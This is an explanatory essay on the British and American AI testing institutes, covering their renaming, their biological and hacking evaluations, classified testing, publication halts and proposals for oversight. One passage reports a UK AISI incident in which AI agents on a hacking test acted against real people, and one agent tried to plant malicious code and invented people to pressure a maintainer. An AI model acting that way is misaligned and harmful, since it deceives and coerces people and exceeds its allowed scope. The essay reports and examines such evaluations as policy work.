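Much of the official testing the public knows about comes from two civilian offices. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the United States created its own under Biden's order of the same year. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

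Both institutes had begun turning towards national security before either government changed its institute's name. The American institute was already working with the NSA on biological risks, and the British one was advertising for biologists who could pass the vetting for Top Secret work.

### Britain drops "safety"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced Britain's name change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better described the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that the AI abilities most relevant to security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months.

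Kyle ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, which he said his department handled through other programmes. It is unclear how much the institute gave up. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He had promised in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, Kyle was mostly excluding subjects that had never been central to the institute's work.

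In 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, had described the institute more broadly, as "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest", according to SC Magazine UK. A later job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio- Level 6 Low*, uses nearly the same phrase with "security" in place of "safety". But it still lists large-scale disruption of society and loss of control over AI among the risks the institute studies. Kyle also included loss of control in his letter, warning that dangers could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

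Kyle's additions are clearer. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which the White House's 2026 framework leaves out. He also named the institute's defence and intelligence partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence.

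Dstl matters most for biology. Its main site is Porton Down, where Britain once ran its biological weapons programme and government scientists now work on defences against such weapons. Its staff help the institute assess whether advanced models have scientific abilities that someone could misuse.

AI Now (2025), a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, saw the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. It warned that such systems have their own security weaknesses. Kyle had described the partnership only as a way to assess risks, but Dstl also develops technology for the armed forces, so the concern was reasonable.

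### The TRAINS taskforce

In Washington the security partners arrived before the new name did. On 20 November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced that it would chair the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its job, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, was to coordinate research and testing on subjects that included biological, chemical and nuclear security. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the institute.) The founding members were:

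- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the health department

Members of the taskforce were to lend experts and equipment, design tests together, and run joint risk assessments and mock attacks on models. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

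A senior NIH official had complained to the Silberman-Robb commission that NIH had no organised way to receive intelligence. NIH's membership in TRAINS gives its staff regular contact with security agencies, at least on AI, but doesn't by itself entitle them to read classified information.

The institute set up the TRAINS taskforce to carry out Biden's Memorandum 25, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. The taskforce can probably continue, because the Commerce Secretary has separately instructed the centre to work with the same security departments.

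### From safety institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick gave those instructions when he announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the US Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said such standards would no longer limit innovators, but CAISI would ensure that AI systems stayed secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory and saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

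| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Chemical, biological and cyber risks; loss of control | Chemical, biological and cyber risks; its place within NIST |
| Added | Research on criminal misuse; a leading role in testing models from any country | Studies of rival countries' AI, including hidden backdoors; opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |
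| Rejected | Work on bias and freedom of speech | "Censorship and regulations" |
| Security partners the minister named | Dstl, the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre, a laboratory for AI security research | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies |

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This protects biological testing, but Lutnick seems to have left less room than Kyle did for dangers that nobody has yet observed.

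Some of the American changes were smaller than they appeared. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government, but NIST slides from the Biden period list a similar role among the tasks that Memorandum 25 gave the old institute. The work on foreign AI was a bigger change. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and judged it behind in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Such comparisons help a government worried about competition with China, but they take up the time of a small staff.

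### Agreements that allow classified tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of models that were still unreleased.

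Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none. If a model refuses every question about weapons, evaluators learn little about what information it could provide, and a determined user might get past the refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing and regularly give CAISI feedback through TRAINS.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments", whereas Lutnick's instructions had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only. This matters for biology because cleared officials could take a model into a secure facility and ask it about the steps at which past weapons programmes failed, without showing those questions to the developer's staff.

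Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments". This goes further than NIST did, because an agreement can allow such tests without anyone carrying them out. NIST did not name the subjects the tests might cover or break down the 40 evaluations by subject. Officials therefore have the developers' permission to run classified biological tests, but no public order has required anyone to run them since Trump rescinded Memorandum 25.

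### CAISSI in late 2026

The American centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

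His replacement, Chris Fall, had a background closer to defence. He had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and the Energy Department, and had led work on defence programmes in the White House science office, according to MeriTalk. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

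The American centre still had no permanent director on 8 November, when the Associated Press published a report on it, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have given it ten times as much.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both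 men to help manage the centre about six months before. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

The name CAISSI was in use by then. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, and the new name probably follows from that order. If so, the latest renaming, unlike Lutnick's in 2025, is not evidence about the centre's work.

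### A neutral name for the network

The two institutes also belong to an international network, which has moved away from the term "safety" without adopting "security". Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the network promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

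After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. A name about measurement also suits members that now describe their work in different ways, though the announcement did not give that as a reason.

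Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes, while France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The American centre added "standards" to its name in June 2025 and has kept the word in its latest name. All three non-American bodies published guidance around the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

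The Canadian institute still calls itself a safety institute, but its guidance recommends keeping sensitive details of tests, such as datasets on CBRN weapons, from the public. The guidance otherwise calls for "maximum transparency" about why and how evaluators test a model. The reasons for withholding details are partly scientific, because developers could train a model on published questions and spoil the test.

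### Whether biological work changed

Biology's official place in the institutes' work barely changed in either country. American officials had asked NIST for ways to evaluate biosecurity risks under Biden's 2023 order, and in July 2024 NIST published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. TRAINS included biological security that November, and Lutnick kept the subject in the American institute's remit in 2025. In Britain, Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons first among his reasons for the institute's new name.

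British job advertisements are better evidence than mandates because they state who can do the work. While the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised for someone to lead research on specialised biology and chemistry models. The post was open only to UK nationals and required Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain normally requires for regular access to Top Secret material. The biological team was therefore hiring for secret work before Kyle's speech in Munich.

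Recent job advertisements set similar conditions. *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* requires security clearance for every appointment to the team. Another advertisement from the AI Security Institute states that applicants may need Developed Vetting, which typically requires around ten years' residence in Britain. The difference between "requires" and "may need" is weak evidence that the conditions have loosened, because the advertisements are for different posts.

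The team is made up of scientists and other specialists rather than intelligence officers. The AI Security Institute's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* describes virologists and bacteriologists working with software engineers, behavioural scientists and biosecurity specialists, and the institute was recruiting another virologist in late summer 2026. But the team's links with the secret side of government seem to be growing. In a mid-2026 advertisement, the AI Security Institute (2026) told applicants that the team would need to "engage more deeply" with AI companies and security services over the next year. Recruiters have reason to exaggerate a job's importance, but less reason to invent this change.

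The renaming thus looks more like a new label for existing biological work than the start of new work. Job advertisements and mandates can't show whether the tests became harder or more frequent, or whether testers began using intelligence in their questions.

### Access and influence

Supporters of the security role can point to the value of using intelligence in tests. Cleared staff at an AI institute can learn from Dstl or the intelligence agencies where past attackers failed, and use that to choose what to test. They can then tell a developer what to fix in unclassified terms, much as the NNSA did with its nuclear warning signs.

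A minister may also find it easier to defend a budget for stopping weapons than one for safety, which is a vaguer aim. UK AISI advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office and calls itself the best-funded team of its kind in the world. But it had strong political backing from the start, so its access and funding aren't due entirely to the new name.

The American centre, CAISI, shows that security work does not necessarily bring influence. It has defence partners and access to unreleased models, but its budget is small and it has lost two directors in quick succession. When the White House created a cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle in July 2026, officials listed the Commerce Department among the participants but did not mention CAISI, according to Zhang of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, who cited CNBC. Some people told the Associated Press that moving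 closer to Trump could finally bring the centre more prominence and money.

Others fear that the White House could politicise the centre's judgments, including those on biological weapons, or soften findings that the AI industry disliked. No one has shown that either has happened. Intelligence analysts can take complaints about politicisation to ODNI's ombuds, but neither the Associated Press nor Reuters mentions a similar protection for the centre's staff.

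### Who gets left out

The harm to science is clearest in the British advertisements. Many biologists at British universities come from abroad, and a rule that limits a post to UK nationals excludes them regardless of their expertise. The residence requirement for Developed Vetting can also rule out British citizens who have spent several years in a foreign laboratory, which is a common way to build a career in biology. Joshua Lederberg objected in 1967 that Detrick's advisers were people officials considered "safe and clearable". An institute that hires only people who can get clearances risks a similar bias, although it can still recruit specialists with no earlier tie to government.

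Burns's removal shows that requiring political trust can also reduce the pool of candidates. If the Post's account is right, officials turned him away because he had worked at a leading developer, even though he knew how it builds and tests its models.

Academics can still help with unclassified tests without joining, and can criticise an institute's methods if it publishes them. The network's first guidance, which it finished in time for the Seoul meeting, is meant for outside evaluators. Scientists without security clearance can't check a test built on secret intelligence, and they may never learn that an institute has run one.

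The narrower agenda is a separate problem from clearances. Kyle could have kept bias in the institute's remit and still required vetting for its virologists. An institute devoted to weapons could do most of its biological work openly and restrict the part that needs intelligence to a few cleared staff. That arrangement would resemble the division in Memorandum 25 and let foreign scientists work on everything except the secret questions.

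## What governments publish and withhold about AI and biological weapons

An institute that runs its most sensitive biological tests in secret can still publish how many questions it asked, how it scored the answers and how well people did without a model. An attacker could not learn what to do from these details. The British and American institutes publish much more of this information about their hacking tests than about their biological ones.

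Policymakers most need to know the *uplift*, or how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than without it. To measure it, researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. In an invented example, 20 of 100 people succeed with only the internet, and 30 of 100 succeed when they also have a model. The researchers could report this as an uplift of 10 percentage points or as a 50 per cent increase in the success rate. Either way, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2 points worse with the model to 22 points better, so even a study of 200 people wouldn't settle whether the model had helped. Readers who see only the headline figure can't tell how reliable it is.

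The American government is still working out how to run such studies. In December 2026 NIST was asking for comments on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with a deadline of 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.)

### Hacking and biology in the same report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allows a direct comparison of the two subjects because the centre tested the same Chinese model on both. GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The table shows what readers can learn about each subject.

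| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability | 41 software flaws to exploit and 285 security puzzles | Two sets of science questions that mix biology with physics and chemistry |
| Ability compared with other models | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | No comparison for biology alone |
| Questions used to test safeguards | 30 malicious requests | Number not given |
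| Subjects of those questions | Planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage, evading defences | Described only as "sensitive" |
| People tested for comparison | None | None |
| Margins of error | On the ability scores | On the mixed science scores |
| Assumed attacker | Someone who states a malicious purpose and may use a published jailbreak | Someone who may use a published jailbreak |

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer full of the expected keywords would be rated more dangerous than a short correct one.

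On one set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent, against 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.0 for GPT-5.5. Each score could be off by about 3 points, so these gaps may be due to chance. GLM-5.2 seems to know nearly as much science as good American models while refusing fewer risky questions. That is a reason to worry, but the tests didn't measure uplift, because nobody tried to do anything with the answers. CAISI also warned that people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so these results show only the least that a determined user could get from it.

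CAISI may have had a good reason not to describe the biological questions, since their subjects would show what officials consider most dangerous. The harm in publishing the number of questions is harder to see. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI itself sought comments early in 2026 on draft guidance meant to make such tests more transparent and easier to reproduce.

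Other American reports are less useful for biology. CAISI's November 2025 test of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, scientific knowledge and mathematics. In 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A biodefense official can't tell from that overall figure how far the model lags in biology, if it lags at all.

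American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. Every model NIST has listed as the subject of an evaluation since June 2025 is Chinese, although the centre also tests American models, sometimes before release. It was more open in late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published reports on both.

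### What Britain publishes on biology

Britain's first technical report, AISI (2024), covered five models already in public use. It assessed, among other things, whether the models could provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests to describe how models' abilities were changing.

In 2026 AISI published separate assessments of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, the last jointly with CAISI. Its blog lists no equivalent post from that year on a single model's biological abilities. The two posts it published on biology, both on 26 October, were about protective measures.

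One study tested whether developers of specialised protein models can make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The institute found that this worked and was selective, but that someone who downloaded the model might undo it with further training. The other study tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. If they can, an access list protects the tool less than its owners think, because a scientific paper may be enough to reproduce it. In 2012, the bird flu board similarly had to guess how much a reader could do with a written method.

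Along with secrecy, the difficulty of testing probably contributes to the imbalance between hacking and biology. A computer can check almost at once whether a model has broken into a test network, while a realistic test of biological uplift needs volunteers, a laboratory and a harmless task similar enough to a harmful one to be informative.

### Two numbers that are not uplift

A 2025 benchmark study found that frontier models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, a much-quoted figure. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, cites it in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) as a sign of where the models are heading, but notes that the benchmark measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. The figure ranks the models against people who took the same test. It doesn't mean that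 the models got 94 per cent of the answers right, or that a beginner with a model could match a virologist in the laboratory, where much of the skill is hard to put into words.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security specialists, and 70 per cent thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Some of these experts may have seen secret evidence and others may have been thinking of the same public benchmarks, but the percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

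### The halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on hacking tests, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's account. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

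The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They also described a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The Commerce Department had already become less open in May, when it removed details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

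The reports CAISI had been publishing mostly compared Chinese models that anyone could download and test. Fear of biological misuse would be a good reason to withhold a report on which American model gives the best laboratory advice, but it is a weaker reason to stop publishing these comparisons.

The halt was also shorter and narrower than some later accounts suggest. In November the Associated Press wrote, in the article carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". But the GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, and it includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI probably released it at least nine days after its cover date. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also came out in July, and NIST lists a later item on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, as well as guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.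 The missing reports are on American models, and the centre had published few of those even before June.

### What Congress asked

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, sent the first of three letters from members of Congress on 26 June. He asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

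On 3 August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent the administration nine questions about how it decides to restrict an AI model. They asked which agencies judge the risk, what standards those agencies use, and how a company can challenge a decision. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and under what legal authority. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would have kept the rules separate from classified details.

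Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary ten days later. He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed the testing agreements from the website. He mainly objected that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either, so a subject can be dropped even while reports continue to appear.

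None of the three letters mentions biological weapons. The senators' questions about agencies and standards would cover biological tests, but an official could answer them fully by describing the tests for hacking.

### The incident Britain disclosed

Britain's AISI published an account of its own mistakes while American officials were restricting reports on other people's models. *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which some AI agents trying to solve a hacking challenge acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

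The institute reported that it had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute admitted that it had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had worded some instructions so badly that the agent concluded the task was impossible by permitted means. It said it was arranging an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In October it published follow-up posts on its security changes and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

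This is impressive openness, but it doesn't show that Britain would be as open about a biological test. The institute had to warn the people its agents had approached and GitHub, which hosted the software project, so the story might well have come out anyway. The report also didn't reveal a method that would help someone make a weapon.

The badly worded instructions are the most relevant part for biology. They were discovered because the agents did something alarming in public. A similar mistake in a classified biological test would probably just produce a wrong score, and only the people who made it could notice.

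### Who knows what

Estimating how much a model adds to the danger of a biological attack requires knowing what the model can do, who is trying to misuse it, and whether its advice would work in a laboratory. Developers have the models and the records of suspicious use. Intelligence agencies know most about hostile groups and governments. Universities have much of the laboratory knowledge. Each can therefore check only part of the estimate.

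According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that would enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic thought the cases showed that state actors of concern were involved in significant dual-use research and routinely got around its access controls, but not that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

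Anthropic could see what these users typed, but acknowledged that intent is hard to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide it. An intelligence agency might know whether a laboratory belongs to a weapons programme. A virologist who works on the same family of viruses might recognise an ordinary experiment, or notice that one step makes no sense for a vaccine. Without both kinds of knowledge, it is hard to tell a real threat from a false alarm. The yellow rain affair shows how long a false alarm can last when the specialists who could explain the evidence never see it.

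The law also discourages developers from sharing what they find. Hersman points out that a laboratory that shares findings covered by export controls can face civil penalties and criminal liability, so staying silent is often safer, much as it is for an official with a Secret report. Competing companies that pool information may also breach competition law.

### What is worth withholding

Governments have strong reasons to keep the biological questions themselves secret, since publishing them could spoil the test, expose a source or show attackers where to focus their efforts.

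The case for withholding results depends on whether the model is open or closed. A company can fix a closed model before an institute publishes its weaknesses, much as software firms repair a flaw before researchers announce it. That isn't possible with an open model, so reporting that it answers sensitive questions freely may send attackers to it. CAISI published that finding about GLM-5.2 anyway. Publication was probably right, because most attackers could find this out quickly by asking the model, while hospitals, universities and companies choosing a model are less likely to test for it.

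Few of these reasons apply to a description of the method. An institute could publish the number of tasks, the number and training of the participants, the comparison group's score, the margin of error, and whether the test was meant to represent a lone beginner or a state laboratory. The type of attacker matters a great deal because a model that helps a beginner may be of no use to a state laboratory, and the reverse is also possible. If the type of attacker came from intelligence, the institute could omit it and still publish the rest.

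### Outside reviewers with clearances

The most familiar remedy, suggested by the senators' question about independent experts, is to give a few outsiders security clearances and let them read everything. This would have helped with Homeland Security's model of bioterrorism, where the National Academies' peer reviewers had to judge a critique of a Secret document they could not read. A virologist with access to a classified AI test could check whether its questions were realistic and its answers marked fairly.

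The main drawback is that reviewers would be less independent. Hersman expects clearances for people in industry to remain slow to obtain and limited to US citizens, and university scientists would presumably face similar limits. The agency under review would decide who got access, which was Lederberg's complaint about Detrick's advisers. Reviewers would also need officials' approval for their later writing on the subject. Like Rosebury after the war, they might be able to say less in public than colleagues who had no access to secret information.

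An agency could reduce these problems by letting the National Academies choose the reviewers and agreeing in advance to publish their verdict, even if it was only a paragraph long. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, but would at least know that someone outside the agency had done a review.

### Publishing in tiers

A second option is to write several versions of the same report. Intelligence agencies already do this with a *tear line*, a mark in a document below which the text is safe for readers with less access. Hersman considers tear lines and fixed dates for lowering a document's classification essential for sharing information with AI companies.

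A version of this kind could have warned Colin Powell about Curveball without revealing the source's name. For AI tests, the public could see a description of the method, developers could get a list of weaknesses to fix, and only cleared officials would see the questions and the intelligence behind them. The nuclear agency's list of warning signs for Anthropic was already a version of this kind.

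Writing several versions takes time, and the shorter ones tend to lose caveats. A tier for vetted scientists without clearances would be the hardest to run, because someone would have to decide which scientists qualify across many countries. The American government tried to decide this for the bird flu papers and gave up. The public tier would be a sensible place to start, since it needs no access list and could have been added to the GLM-5.2 assessment in a few lines.

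### Research centres as assessors

Under Trump's June order, the director of the NSA helps set the classified standard for hacking ability and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that work almost entirely for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre.

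The centres would check the evaluations, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with the way the government approves cloud computing services. The extra step would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

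Liu wrote the proposal for hacking tests and chose centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Biological tests would need different centres, and the Energy Department's national laboratories are better candidates. Most of them have the same legal status as the centres Liu chose, and ten already belong to the TRAINS taskforce.

This would address a weakness in Homeland Security's biodefense work, where the department paying for laboratory projects also housed the group that checked them against the treaty. But a research centre that doesn't depend on developers still depends on the government. The intelligence agencies left Lawrence Livermore's 2020 study of the origin of COVID-19 out of their public assessments. If an assessor can't publish even a short summary, its findings could be left out in the same way, however good they are.

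### A fusion centre

Hersman makes the most ambitious proposal, an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from the government and AI companies would combine secret intelligence with the companies' reports of misuse. The center would also run classified tests of frontier models, advise on whether to release dual-use data, and pass on warnings in a crisis. She would start with biology because there is fairly wide agreement that the danger is coming, and government and industry have no standing channel for sharing information about it.

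Much of the proposal is about persuading companies to take part. The government could not use what companies shared to punish them. Companies would share suspicious patterns, risky prompts and findings about their models, but not logs that identified users. They would also help govern the centre, which would have no role in spying abroad or police work at home. The centre would give most company staff, especially those who aren't US citizens, summaries instead of access.

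Such a centre could have given NIH the organised channel for intelligence it lacked in 2005, if health agencies had staff there. It could also have told Anthropic whether any of its five cases matched a known weapons programme. Of the four remedies, only this one would routinely bring together the developers' records and the agencies' intelligence.

It would also be the most expensive. It would need secure buildings and computers, cleared staff, and probably new laws on export controls and liability. Companies would share control of a body that tests their products, which could make it reluctant to report bad results. Hersman hoped to use a 120-day deadline in Trump's June memorandum for building partnerships with industry, but the deadline passed in early October.

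The National Biosurveillance Integration Center is a discouraging precedent, because most agencies did not give it their raw data. Hersman is right to insist that companies and agencies should both get something useful back, since many of the biosurveillance centre's partners found that they did not. She gives universities no particular role, though some of the cleared experts could come from them. Without cleared experts, the proposed centre could match a suspicious account to a foreign laboratory and still misjudge whether the experiment would work.
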